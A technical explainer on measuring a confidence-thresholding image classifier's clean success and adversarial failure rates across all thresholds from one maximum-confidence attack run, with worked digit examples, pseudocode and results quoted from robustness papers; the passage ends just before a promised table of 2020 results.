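# Tracing a classifier's accuracy and robustness across all thresholds from one attack run

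## What the curve shows and why one threshold is not enough

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, it might label an email as spam or not spam, or a digit in a photographed house number as 0 through 9. Most current classifiers are neural networks that give every class a confidence score between 0 and 1. The scores add up to 1, and the class with the highest score becomes the answer. A score of 0.95 does not necessarily mean a 95% chance of being right, and someone who can tamper with the input can raise or lower the score.

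The operator sets a threshold, t, and the classifier answers only when its top score reaches t. Otherwise it refuses, and the operator can pass the input to a person or drop it. Raising t makes the classifier stricter, and changing t requires no retraining.

Refusal is attractive as a defence because an attacker may find it easy to change an answer but hard to make the wrong answer confident. Clean data are test inputs that no attacker has altered. An adversarial example is an input designed to force an error, usually through a change too small for a person to care about. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a guide to testing defences against such inputs, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask evaluators to state a threat model: what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which changes to the input are allowed. They advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence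 works, which here includes the refusal rule.

For images, a single number, the perturbation budget ε, often limits the allowed changes. Under the most common measure, a budget of 0.03 on pixel values between 0 and 1 means that no pixel may change by more than 0.03. The assumption is that such a small change doesn't alter what the picture shows, so the right answer stays the same.

### Success rate and failure rate

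The success rate at a threshold is the share of all clean inputs that the classifier answers, and answers correctly. The failure rate is the share of all attacked inputs for which the attacker obtains a wrong answer that passes the threshold. For N test inputs $x_n$ with true classes $y_n$:

$$S(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_n)=y_n,\; c(x_n)\ge t\big]$$

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}\big[\hat y(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n,\; c(x_n+\delta)\ge t\big]$$

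Here $\hat y$ is the top class, $c$ is its confidence and $\delta$ is the attacker's change. The maximum in the second line means that an input counts as a failure if any change within the budget succeeds. The budget includes making no change, so an input that the classifier already gets confidently wrong also counts as a failure.

Both sums run over all N inputs, including the refused ones, so a classifier that answers only one clean input in a hundred, and answers it correctly, has a success rate of 1% despite perfect accuracy on the inputs it answers. The clean refusal rate, the share of clean inputs refused at the threshold, accounts for most of the shortfall from 100%. A forced refusal, which the attacker causes by lowering the model's confidence, counts toward neither S nor F.

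Ten handwritten digits with invented scores illustrate the two rates. The last column gives each digit's highest wrong confidence, which is the largest confidence an attack reached in any incorrect class within the threat model.

| Item | Answer on clean input | Clean confidence | Highest wrong confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 2 | correct | 0.98 | 0.62 |
| 3 | correct | 0.97 | 0.45 |
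| 4 | correct | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| 5 | correct | 0.92 | 0.55 |
| 6 | correct | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| 7 | correct | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| 8 | correct | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| 9 | correct | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.66 | 0.93 |

At t = 0.7 the classifier answers items 1 to 8 and gets them all right, so the success rate is 80%. It turns away items 9 and 10, a clean refusal rate of 20%. Under attack, items 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10 reach a wrong confidence of 0.7 or more, so the failure rate is 50%. At t = 0.9 the same table gives a success rate of 50% and a failure rate of 30%. (Above one half, a wrong class that reaches the threshold must also be the top class, so the last column settles the matter.)

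### Reading the plot

Each threshold gives one point on a plot with the failure rate on the horizontal axis and the success rate on the vertical axis. A sweep recomputes both rates from stored scores at many thresholds, and the resulting points form the curve. A good classifier's curve stays close to the upper left corner, where the classifier gives many right answers on clean data and few wrong ones under attack.

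One end of the curve is at the loosest threshold, t = 0. Nothing falls below this threshold, so the classifier answers every input, and the two rates are its ordinary accuracy and error under attack. A paper that reports only these two numbers gives one point on the curve.

Raising t can only remove answers, so both rates fall or stay the same, and the curve runs down and to the left. In the example, it passes through 90% success and 70% failure at t = 0.6, then 40% and 10% at t = 0.95, then 20% and 0% at t = 0.98. When t is high enough, the classifier refuses every input and both rates are zero. Any classifier can reach that point, even a useless one, so a failure rate of zero means very little without the success rate.

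### Two models that change places

Suppose a second classifier, tested on the same ten digits, has a 90% success rate and a 90% failure rate at t = 0.6. The first classifier looks better there, with the same success rate and only 70% failure. But at t = 0.9, the second is better on both counts, with 60% success and 10% failure compared with the first's 50% and 30%. Someone who tested only at 0.6 would not see this reversal and would pick the wrong model for a strict threshold such as 0.9.

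This happens with real networks. *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training* (Stutz, Hein and Schiele, 2020) compares its method, CCAT, with ordinary adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images with their correct labels. CCAT trains the network to spread its confidence evenly over all classes as an image moves away from its clean version. An attack can usually change such a network's top class, but it has trouble making the network confident in the wrong class. The table gives each method's error under attack, in percent, first with no threshold and then with a threshold that accepts 99% of correctly classified clean images. SVHN is a collection of photographed house numbers, and CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs of objects and animals.

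| Training method | SVHN, no threshold | SVHN, with threshold | CIFAR-10, no threshold | CIFAR-10, with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 56.9 | 54.9 | 61.3 | 60.9 |
| CCAT | 91.0 | 38.5 | 95.0 | 63.0 |

Without a threshold, CCAT is far worse on both SVHN and CIFAR-10, and a reader who saw only those columns would have dismissed it. With a threshold, it is clearly better on SVHN and slightly worse on CIFAR-10.

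To compute these errors, Stutz and colleagues divide by the number of inputs that pass the threshold in clean or attacked form, whereas the failure rate defined above divides by the number of all inputs. The threshold is so lenient that roughly 96% of the inputs pass, so the different denominator changes the SVHN figures by two or three points at most and doesn't change their order.

They were also right to give each network its own threshold, about 0.6 for CCAT on SVHN. One network's scores may be higher than another's, so the same t can be strict for one and loose for the other. Plotting both curves on the same axes avoids this problem, because readers can compare the networks' failure rates at the same success rate.

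Stutz and colleagues make a case for using a single threshold. Their main results use only the 99% threshold because they regard rejecting many good clean inputs as unacceptable, and an operator would have to do that along most of the curve. For the same reason, their main results leave out the area under the ROC curve, a popular one-number summary of how well a score separates good inputs from attacked ones over all thresholds. Their SVHN results support leaving it out. Of seven versions of CCAT, the one with the largest area (0.74) had an error of 43.0% at the 99% threshold, while a version with an area of 0.64 had an error of 32.8%.

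That is a good argument against reducing the curve to its area, but a weaker one against drawing the curve, which Stutz and colleagues also do. The tolerable refusal rate depends on what happens to the refused inputs, and an operator with human reviewers might accept a rate of 10% without much trouble. The operating point is the threshold chosen for use, together with its rates. An evaluator usually can't know in advance which operating point each reader will need.

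### What a sweep saves

The attack takes most of the computation. One of the main attacks Stutz and colleagues used takes 1,000 steps from each of 11 starting points (ten random ones and the unaltered image), and they attacked 1,000 test images. At one model evaluation per step, that is 11 million evaluations. The true number is higher because the attack also uses an extra forward pass to check whether each step helped before keeping it.

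Repeating the attack for each of 100 thresholds would take 1.1 billion evaluations. A sweep takes the original 11 million, plus one for each clean image. Comparing the 2,000 stored scores against 100 thresholds then requires 200,000 comparisons, which a laptop does in well under a second. This reduction depends on using a single attack that serves every threshold. A maximum-confidence attack does this because it keeps raising confidence in a wrong class after the first misclassification.

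Other curves in this literature look similar but take much more computation, because each point is a new model. TRADES, a training method that Stutz and colleagues use as a baseline, adds to the usual training loss a weighted penalty for predictions that change under attack. Each value of the weight requires training and attacking another network, so ten points take ten training runs and ten attack runs.

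The proportion of attacked images in the training data works the same way. When Stutz and colleagues raised it from half to all on SVHN, error under attack fell from 56.0% to 48.3% and clean error rose from 2.5% to 4.6%, both at the 99% threshold. Each setting required training a separate network. A retraining curve is useful for deciding what to train, but an operator who already has a network can move only along that network's threshold curve.

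A plot of accuracy against perturbation budget instead varies the attacker and keeps the classifier fixed. Carlini and colleagues call it one of the most useful diagnostic curves, but for many attacks the simple way to draw it requires a new run at every budget.

### Where the curve comes from

Plots of error against threshold for attacked inputs go back at least to Abbasi and Gagné's *Robustness to Adversarial Examples through an Ensemble of Specialists* (2017). They combined networks trained on subsets of easily confused classes with one trained on all classes, expecting the networks to disagree about attacked images, which would lower the combined confidence. For MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, they plotted two errors as the threshold rose. The first was the share of clean images that the ensemble misclassified or wrongly refused, which is one minus the success rate. The second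 was the share of all attacked images that the ensemble accepted and misclassified, which has the same form as the failure rate.

The attack was the weak part of Abbasi and Gagné's evaluation. They made their adversarial examples against a different network and then tested the ensemble on them, so the examples weren't designed to make the ensemble confidently wrong. Their curves may well look better than the worst case.

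Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot proposed the tradeoff curve as an evaluation method in a paper on attacks against confidence-thresholding models, which they submitted to ICLR 2019, a machine-learning conference. A companion report, *New CleverHans Feature* (Goodfellow, 2018), calls these "success-fail curves" and draws several for a single MNIST classifier, one for each strength of attack. The curve from a 40-step attack looks better than the curve from a 1,000-step one, even though the classifier is the same. Goodfellow recommends that a paper defending a method publish only the curve from the strongest attack, because any attack gives only a lower bound on the true failure rate and the strongest gives the tightest.

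Carlini and colleagues added the idea to their checklist a few months later, under the flaws serious enough to invalidate an evaluation. They say a defence that refuses inputs should come with an ROC curve, to show how much clean accuracy is lost at each threshold. An ROC curve is closely related to the success-fail curve, but Stutz and colleagues start from only the clean inputs that the classifier gets right when they compute it. Their curve would therefore leave out item 10 in the table above, although an attacker gets a wrong answer there at 0.93.

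Later work still uses a curve but sometimes varies something other than the threshold. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) argues for judging classifiers that can refuse by a whole curve, but it varies the size of the input change below which a refusal counts as an error. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, sweeps the threshold for one of its results. It uses the risk-coverage curve, which plots the error among answered inputs against the share of inputs answered. The area under that curve, where smaller is better, averaged 0.30 on clean inputs and 0.80 under attack. Under attack, refusing by confidence did worse than not refusing at all.

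## Running one attack that serves every threshold

The formula for the failure rate contains a maximum over the attacker's changes. Above t = 1/2, the same altered input is the attacker's best choice at every threshold, so the attack doesn't have to be rerun when t changes.

### Why one attack is enough above one half

Write $f_k(x')$ for the score of class k on an altered input x'. For a test input x with true class y, define

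$$m(x')=\max_{k\ne y} f_k(x'),\qquad M=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} m(x+\delta)$$

Here m is the highest score that any incorrect class gets on x', and M is the input's highest wrong confidence.

Take a threshold above 1/2. If the classifier gives a wrong answer on x' that passes, then an incorrect class scored at least t, so m(x') ≥ t. The reverse also holds. If m(x') ≥ t, one incorrect class has more than half of the total score and the other classes share less than half, so the incorrect class comes top and becomes the answer. The attacker therefore wins with x' exactly when m(x') ≥ t, and wins on the input exactly when some allowed change gets that far, which means M ≥ t. The failure rate becomes a count:

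$$F(t)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[M_n\ge t\big],\qquad t>\tfrac12$$

The threshold no longer appears inside the maximum. If any change beats a threshold of 0.9, say with a wrong confidence of 0.93, then the change that maximises wrong confidence also beats that threshold, because it reaches at least 0.93.

Wu, Jang and colleagues (2018), in *Reinforcing Adversarial Robustness using Model Confidence Induced by Adversarial Training*, used this approach on CIFAR-10. They took 1,000 test images that an adversarially trained network classified correctly. For each image, they targeted each of the nine wrong classes, using ten random starting points and 100 steps, and kept the most confident wrong result. They then applied three thresholds to these results. The table gives the percentage of images on which the attack still produced an accepted wrong answer.

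| Perturbation budget | No threshold | t = 0.90 | t = 0.95 | t = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 11 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.0 |
| 0.015 | 14 | 5.4 | 2.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.020 | 21.7 | 14.7 | 9 | 3.8 |
| 0.030 | 34.7 | 29.7 | 26.8 | 16.0 |

Each row needs its own attack, but the thresholds within a row need only comparisons. The success rates in the table aren't quite failure rates, because Wu and colleagues left out images that the network already got wrong. At the strictest threshold, 0.99, the network accepted only 73% to 77% of the clean images. Thresholds gave almost no protection to a normally trained network. At the smallest budget, the attack succeeded on 99.3% of images with no threshold and on 98.9% at t = 0.99.

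Goodfellow, Qin and Berthelot named the procedure MaxConfidence in their ICLR submission. In the companion report, Goodfellow writes that someone attacking a single input doesn't need to know the defender's threshold as long as it is at least 1/2. According to the documentation for the *attacks module* of CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, MaxConfidence gives the optimal failure rate at every threshold above 0.5 if the underlying optimiser is optimal. (The two ranges differ only at exactly 0.5, where a wrong class can tie with the true one.) No practical optimiser is guaranteed to be optimal, so a real attack may stop short of M.

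### What goes wrong below one half

With three or more classes, an incorrect class can pass a threshold below 1/2 without being the top class. Suppose an attacker has two possible changes to an image:

| Change | True class | Wrong class | Other wrong class | Classifier's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | correct |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 | wrong |

An attack that maximises wrong-class confidence keeps A and discards B, because 0.45 is more than 0.40. But only B causes an error, which passes at t = 0.35, so an evaluator who stores A and checks its top class will miss that failure. An evaluator who stores only the number 0.45 can wrongly infer a failure at t = 0.42, where the classifier answers A correctly and refuses B.

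A classifier with two classes never has this problem, because its top score is always at least 1/2. With more classes, an input whose highest wrong confidence, M, is above 1/2 also avoids it at every threshold, because the change that reaches M makes the classifier err with confidence M. In the ten-digit table, only items 1 and 3 could have the problem.

Still, a full curve starts at t = 0, so it always includes low thresholds where the shortcut may fail. The no-threshold errors quoted earlier for CCAT come from this kind of attack, so they may be slightly too low. The thresholded SVHN error doesn't have this problem because its threshold was about 0.6.

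The repair is to keep the most confident result among the inputs that the classifier actually gets wrong:

$$E=\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\big\{c(x+\delta)\;:\;\hat y(x+\delta)\ne y\big\}$$

E is −1 if no change causes an error. For every threshold t from 0 to 1, the attacker wins exactly when E ≥ t. When M is above 1/2, E equals M.

The attack has to keep this record while it runs, because B can't be recovered once it is discarded. Even then, an optimiser that maximises wrong-class scores might go straight to A without passing through B. Anyone who cares about the low end of the curve should add a run aimed at plain misclassification and put its results into the same record.

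### The attack, step by step

The procedure below keeps both numbers, M as `wrong` and E as `error`.

```
for each test input x with true class y:
    wrong = highest score of any incorrect class on x
    error = top score on x if the answer is wrong, otherwise -1
    for each incorrect class k and each starting point:
        x' = starting point
        repeat a fixed number of times:
            change x' to raise the score of k, staying within the budget
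            score x', and update wrong and error if it beats them
    store wrong and error
```

The first two assignments make the unaltered input a candidate, because an attack that starts from a different point can end with less confidence in a wrong class than the clean image already had. Without this step, the curve could show fewer confident errors under attack than on clean data, which is impossible for a true worst case.

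The inner loop runs for a fixed number of steps, even after it finds a misclassification. Goodfellow points out that an attacker who only wants errors should stop at the first misclassification of each input. This saves computation when only accuracy under attack matters, but it can make a threshold sweep overstate robustness. Suppose the attack first reaches a wrong class at a confidence of 0.52 and would have reached 0.95 with another hundred steps. Stopping early stores 0.52, so the sweep counts the input as refused at t = 0.9, although the full attack would have succeeded.

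For the same reason, evaluators should be careful about reusing adversarial images from an earlier accuracy test. Attacks that minimise the change to the image are the worst for this purpose, because they are designed to produce images just past the boundary between two classes. CleverHans includes one by Carlini and Wagner, with a setting for how strongly the classifier should favour the wrong class. The default is zero. Raising it produces more confident errors but requires a larger change, and the attack still targets a fixed level of confidence instead of the highest level the budget allows.

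Updating the record at every step matters because gradient steps can overshoot. An attack may reach 0.91 at step 400 but finish at 0.84, and the attacker would use the input from step 400.

The loop over incorrect classes follows MaxConfidence, which runs an existing attack against each target class. This takes nine runs per starting point for ten classes and 999 for a thousand. The alternative is to maximise over all the incorrect classes in one run, where each step raises the confidence of whichever incorrect class is currently highest. This takes much less compute, but it can settle on the wrong class. A class that leads early may reach a confidence of only 0.7, while another that rises more slowly at first could have reached 0.95.

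Some evidence suggests that the extra runs help. *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* reports that its high-confidence attack, which uses separate targets, is stronger against CCAT than the single-run attack of Stutz and colleagues. The two attacks may differ in other ways, so the separate targets may not account for all of the gain.

### Why lowering the true class's score is not enough

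The usual attack in robustness testing maximises the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln f_y(x')$. This loss depends only on the true class's score, so the attack pushes that score as low as possible, regardless of which other classes gain confidence.

With ten classes, one change to an input might give the true class a probability of 0.01 and each wrong class 0.11. Another might give the true class 0.08 and a single wrong class 0.92. The usual attack keeps the first change because its loss is higher, but the classifier rejects the result at any threshold above 0.11. The second passes a threshold of 0.9. Maximizing the loss and maximizing confidence in a wrong class are guaranteed to favor the same change only when there are two classes, because any probability one class loses goes to the other.

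A low score for the true class is necessary for a confident error, though, since a wrong class can't reach t unless the true class is at or below 1 − t. Wu and colleagues use this to bound the whole curve. Every input that fails at t has a worst-case loss of at least $-\ln(1-t)$. If L is the average worst-case loss over all inputs, then for t above 1/2

$$F(t)\le\frac{L}{-\ln(1-t)}$$

With L = 0.5, the failure rate can't exceed 22% at t = 0.9 or 11% at t = 0.99. The bound helps explain why adversarial training, which tries to keep L small, makes confidence useful for refusing attacked inputs. But the bound is a poor substitute for running the attack, because it can be very loose. L is also a worst case that an attack can only estimate from below, so a bound calculated from attack results isn't guaranteed to hold.

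Accuracy under attack can also be a poor guide to the confidence scores of networks other than CCAT. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (2026) compares robust training methods on CIFAR-10 using AUGRC, which summarizes how many inputs the classifier accepts but misclassifies across all thresholds. IKL-AT and TRADES-AWP were among the existing methods with the highest accuracy under attack, but their AUGRC under attack was comparatively poor. AT-AWP had lower accuracy under attack but the best combined score on clean and attacked images among the existing methods.

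### PGD-Conf

Stutz and colleagues built an attack for this purpose and called it PGD-Conf. PGD stands for projected gradient descent, a standard method that repeatedly changes the input in a direction that improves some objective and then brings it back within the budget. PGD-Conf uses the single-run objective:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\max_{k\ne y} f_k(x+\delta)$$

At each step, the attack computes whether raising or lowering each pixel would increase the objective. It then follows a running average of these directions, with 90% of the weight on the previous average and 10% on the new direction. This momentum helps it keep going when individual gradients are erratic.

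The attack then tries a move of at most 0.001 per pixel, brings the result back within the budget, and scores it. If the objective has gone up, the attack accepts the move. If not, it keeps the previous input and divides the step size for that image by 1.1. Stutz and colleagues call this backtracking, and it stops the attack from repeatedly overshooting a narrow peak. After 1,000 steps, the attack returns the best input it found.

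Stutz and colleagues tested these parts separately on SVHN. The table gives the error under attack (in percent) at the 99% threshold. Every attack except the one in the last row starts from the unaltered image.

| Version of the attack | Adversarial training | CCAT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither momentum nor backtracking, 300 steps | 30.8 | 2.6 |
| Momentum only, 300 steps | 38.1 | 2.6 |
| Both, 200 steps | 46.2 | 5.0 |
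| Both, 1,000 steps | 49.9 | 22.8 |
| Both, 2,000 steps | 50.1 | 23.3 |
| Both, 2,000 steps, random start | 51.8 | 5.2 |

The attacks in the first three rows take about the same amount of compute, counting backtracking's extra forward pass. CCAT's error on clean SVHN images at this threshold is about 2.1%, so the versions without backtracking barely raised it. Someone using one of them would have reported 2.6% for CCAT and 30.8% or 38.1% for adversarial training, and would have thought CCAT nearly unbreakable. An attack therefore needs to optimise well, in addition to having the right objective.

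The starting point matters even more for CCAT, where a random start lowers the measured error from 23.3% to 5.2%. This is probably because CCAT's training leaves the scores nearly flat toward the edge of the budget, so an attack that starts there has little slope to follow. The scores still vary near the clean image. A random start works slightly better against the adversarially trained network, so it makes sense to use both kinds of start.

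### The condition for sweeping any setting

The argument for thresholds is a special case of something more general. Let s be the setting to vary, and let r(x') be a number computed from a candidate input. One attack run serves every value of s if the rule for the attacker's success has the form

$$\text{success with } x' \text{ at setting } s \iff r(x')\ge h(s)$$

Each candidate's r must stay the same at every setting, although the bar h that it has to clear can change. The candidate with the highest r then succeeds at every setting where any candidate does, so r is the only number that needs to be stored.

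For thresholds above 1/2, r is the highest wrong-class score and h(t) is t. Below 1/2, success also depends on whether the true class has a higher score, which can't be determined from the highest wrong-class score alone. The repair accounts for this by setting r to −1 for any candidate that the classifier gets right.

Only the ranking of candidates for the same input matters. For instance, an attack can maximise $\ln f_k$ instead of $f_k$, because the logarithm keeps the order and gives a stronger gradient when the score is small. But it can't freely switch to an objective that orders the candidates differently, as the cross-entropy example showed.

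A setting fails the condition if one candidate succeeds and another fails at one value of the setting, and the reverse happens at a second value. No single stored candidate can then represent the attacker at both values.

### What else the shortcut assumes

The derivation treats a candidate's score as a fixed number, but some defences add randomness, so the same input gets a different score each time. Suppose one candidate always gets a wrong confidence of 0.80, while another gets 0.95 half the time and 0.60 the other half. At t = 0.7, the first always succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. At t = 0.9, the first never succeeds and the second still succeeds half the time. The best candidate therefore depends on the threshold, and storing only the one with the higher average (0.80 against 0.775) would miss the attacks that succeed at 0.9. Goodfellow suggests choosing the candidate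 that performs best over several calls to the model. For a threshold curve, this choice must be made separately at each t, using the success rate at that threshold.

The attacker's options must also stay the same as t changes. This condition fails if the attacker may try again after every refusal, because a stricter threshold causes more refusals and so allows more attempts. It also fails if the system sends low-confidence inputs to a second classifier instead of refusing them. Changing t then changes which classifier answers, so the first classifier's stored scores no longer determine the outcome.

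The method also assumes that the attacker can try many candidates before committing to one. A service might ban accounts that seem to be experimenting, but Goodfellow notes that an attacker with a copy of the model can experiment on the copy and submit only the final choice. Time is a more serious limit. An attacker who doesn't know the original input in advance and has only a moment to alter it may not be able to search for long, even with a perfect copy of the model. The stored maximum then overstates what this attacker could do.

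When computing time is limited, an attacker with many inputs does better by knowing the threshold t, as Goodfellow explains, because they can stop work on inputs that have already passed it and concentrate on the rest. An evaluator's single run has to keep attacking every input, including those already at 0.95, since somebody may later ask about 0.99. Each point on the curve is still a valid lower bound, but a run designed for that point's threshold might have found more failures with the same computing time.

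The scheme fails more completely when the attacker sees only whether the system answered or refused, and which answer it gave. At a threshold of t = 0.9, the system refuses whether its confidence in a wrong answer is 0.89 or 0.20, so this attacker can't tell which candidate is closer to success. The attacker also can't distinguish an accepted error at 0.91 from one at 0.99, and so has no way to keep raising confidence after the first success.

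HopSkipJump, an attack included in CleverHans, needs only the model's output labels and uses binary search to approach a decision boundary. When the classifier can refuse, one boundary separates refusals from accepted wrong answers, and it moves with the threshold t. A run at t = 0.7 would therefore tend to produce inputs that score just above 0.7. Evaluating those inputs at t = 0.9 would show almost no failures, even if a new run at 0.9 could find many.

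An attacker with full access to the scores can do everything this weaker attacker can, so the weaker attacker can't succeed more often than the true worst-case curve shows. To measure how often the weaker attacker does succeed, an evaluator has to rerun the attack at each threshold.

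## Computing the curve from stored scores

Once the attack has finished, the evaluator can compute the curve by counting. This requires three stored values for each input: the confidence of the clean answer, whether that answer was correct, and the highest confidence in a wrong answer.

The invented scores for the ten digits below replace the earlier table. The last column, used only later, comes from an attack that stops too early.

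| Item | Answer on clean input | Clean confidence | Highest wrong confidence | Wrong confidence stored by early-stopping attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | correct | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | correct | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 4 | correct | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| 5 | correct | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 6 | correct | 0.81 | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 7 | correct | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.61 |
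| 8 | correct | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.57 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| 10 | wrong | 0.55 | 0.71 | 0.55 |

The algorithm sorts two lists and counts:

```
right = sorted clean confidences of the inputs answered correctly
wrong = sorted highest wrong confidences of all inputs
N = number of all inputs
for t = 0.5 and each distinct score above 0.5 in either list:
    success = (number of entries in right that are at least t) / N
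    failure = (number of entries in wrong that are at least t) / N
    store t, failure, success
```

The clean confidences of items 9 and 10 appear in neither list because a wrong clean answer can't add to the success rate and is already reflected in the highest wrong confidence.

Reading both lists together from the highest score to the lowest traces the curve. It starts at the lower left corner, where the classifier refuses everything, and moves up a tenth for each score in `right` and a tenth to the right for each score in `wrong`. The first six scores are 0.99 (up), 0.98 (right), 0.97 (up), 0.95 (up), 0.93 (right) and 0.92 (up), so at t = 0.9 the success rate is 40% and the failure rate is 20%. Four more scores bring these rates to 60% and 40% at t = 0.75, and they reach 80% and 70% at t = 0.5.

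The curve is a staircase and needs no interpolation, because a threshold between two neighbouring scores gives the same rates as the higher of the two. Stutz and colleagues tried several ways of interpolating an ROC curve to find the threshold that keeps a given share of clean inputs. They found that this distorted the results significantly, especially for shares close to 100%, so they instead sorted the confidences of 1,000 held-out images and picked the threshold from the list.

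Using the scores themselves as thresholds also captures parts of the curve that an evenly spaced grid can miss. For adversarially trained networks on MNIST, the threshold that keeps 99% of correctly classified clean images is 1.00 when rounded to two decimals. Every stricter threshold lies between that threshold and 1, so a grid with steps of 0.01 would skip nearly all of that part of the curve. For the same reason, the evaluator should store scores at full precision.

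### An attack that stops too early

Suppose the evaluator had instead used an attack that stops at the first misclassification. On items 1 to 3 it never changes the answer, so it runs to the end and stores the same values as before. On items 4 to 8 it stops just past the boundary. Items 9 and 10 are already misclassified, so the attack stops before making any change and stores their clean confidences. No stored value exceeds 0.70.

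| Threshold | Success rate | Failure rate, full attack | Failure rate, early-stopping attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 80% | 60% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| 0.90 | 40% | 20% | 0% |

The two attacks give the same results at t = 0.5, so comparing accuracy under attack at that threshold would not reveal the problem. At t = 0.75, the classifier appears to have 60% success and no failures under the early-stopping attack, but its true failure rate is 40%.

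Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) describe the same effect in real classifiers in *Early Methods for Detecting Adversarial Images*. Images from attacks that stop when the wrong class reaches about 50% are often easy to tell from clean images, because classifiers tend to be more confident than that on clean images. They then required the attack on CIFAR-10 to keep the class scores' distance from an even spread within one standard deviation of the clean average. The attack still succeeded on 83% of images, but the Euclidean length of the change rose from 0.43 to 1.38. Some of these larger changes might exceed a fixed perturbation budget, and the evaluator can only find out by maximising confidence within that budget.

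Testing attacks at several confidence levels is only a partial remedy, because each attack still aims at a fixed level. *ML-LOO* (2019), a paper on a method for detecting attacked images, tests the Carlini–Wagner attack with confidence set to 0, to 50, and to a mixture of values from 1 to 29. It does this because earlier researchers had seen another detector, LID, fail when the attack's confidence varied.

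An attack can also run for its full number of steps and still store the wrong scores. On MNIST, Stutz and colleagues attacked their CCAT network with the usual attack, which lowers the true class's score, and with PGD-Conf, their maximum-confidence attack. With no threshold, the usual attack caused errors on 100% of images and PGD-Conf on 45.9%. At a threshold of 0.85, the figures were 0.2% and 7.1%. The clean error was also 0.2% at 0.85, so a sweep of the usual attack's scores would have shown almost no effect from the attack at that threshold.

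In the same experiment, Stutz and colleagues combined all their attacks by keeping the most confident result for each image, and the combined error with no threshold was 48.9%. The worst-case error must be higher, because one of those attacks reached 100% by itself. The likely cause is the problem described earlier for thresholds below one half. CCAT is especially prone to it because it gives many attacked images nearly even scores. Sweeping E instead of M avoids the problem.

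### Which inputs belong in the denominator

Because the failure rate always divides by N, it can never rise with t. The error that Stutz and colleagues report can rise, because its denominator may shrink as the threshold gets stricter. They call it the confidence-thresholded robust error:

$$R(t)=\frac{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;c(x_n+\delta)\ge t}\mathbb{1}[\hat y(x_n+\delta)\ne y_n]}{\sum_n \max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\mathbb{1}[c(x_n+\delta)\ge t]}$$

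The numerator is the number of inputs for which some allowed change produces a wrong answer that passes. The denominator is the number for which some allowed change produces any answer that passes, right or wrong. Making no change again counts as an allowed change.

Stored scores don't give this denominator exactly. For example, an allowed change might raise the classifier's confidence in the correct answer for item 4 from 0.92 to 0.96, but an attack that searches for wrong answers isn't designed to find that change. Stutz and colleagues therefore include an input in the denominator if either its clean version or its stored attacked version passes. This can make the denominator too small and the error too high. They call the result an upper bound, assuming a perfect attack. A weak attack also makes the numerator too small, and then the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound.

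In the example at t = 0.95, items 1, 2 and 3 pass in clean form and item 9 passes in attacked form. One of these four is an error, so R is 1/4. At t = 0.98, only items 1 and 9 remain, and R is 1/2.

| Threshold | Failure rate | Inputs that pass, clean or attacked | Robust error of Stutz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 40% | 9 | 4/9 = 44% |
| 0.90 | 20% | 6 | 2/6 = 33% |
| 0.93 | 20% | 5 | 2/5 = 40% |
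| 0.95 | 10% | 4 | 1/4 = 25% |
| 0.97 | 10% | 3 | 1/3 = 33% |
| 0.98 | 10% | 2 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 0.99 | 0% | 1 | 0/1 = 0% |

Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.98 thus doubles R, although the attacker succeeds on the same single digit. R doubles because the classifier no longer answers two digits that it had been getting right. In general, R rises whenever the inputs that drop out have a lower error rate than all the inputs that passed before.

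Researchers who study refusal without an attacker often use a similar ratio, selective risk, which is the error among accepted inputs. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) describes the usual expectation that rejecting more inputs lowers this error. That is reasonable when errors tend to have low confidence, but an attacker tries to cause high-confidence errors. Even without an attacker, the error can rise slightly as more inputs are rejected. For CCAT on MNIST images with noise, blur and other corruptions, the error among accepted images rose from 5.3% at the threshold that kept 98% of correctly classified clean images to 5.5% at the stricter threshold that kept 95%.

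Both denominators are useful. The ratio computed from stored scores gives the share of answers that would be wrong if an attacker altered every input on which an attack works and left the rest alone, which helps someone decide how far to trust an answer. It also prevents a classifier from getting a low error merely by refusing many inputs. But it makes a poor axis for a threshold curve, because at strict thresholds the denominator is so small that one input can dominate the ratio, as item 9 does here.

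*Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) makes a similar argument for clean data and recommends dividing the errors by all inputs. The area under the selective-risk curve, which summarises performance over all thresholds, gives too much weight to high-confidence errors. Dividing by all inputs removes this excess weight.

### The 2020 results at one threshold

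Stutz and colleagues reported the robust error, R, at their 99% threshold for the worst result over all their attacks, so the figures below are somewhat higher than the earlier ones from PGD-Conf alone. The figures date from 2020 and come from small networks, so they are a poor guide to which training method is best today.

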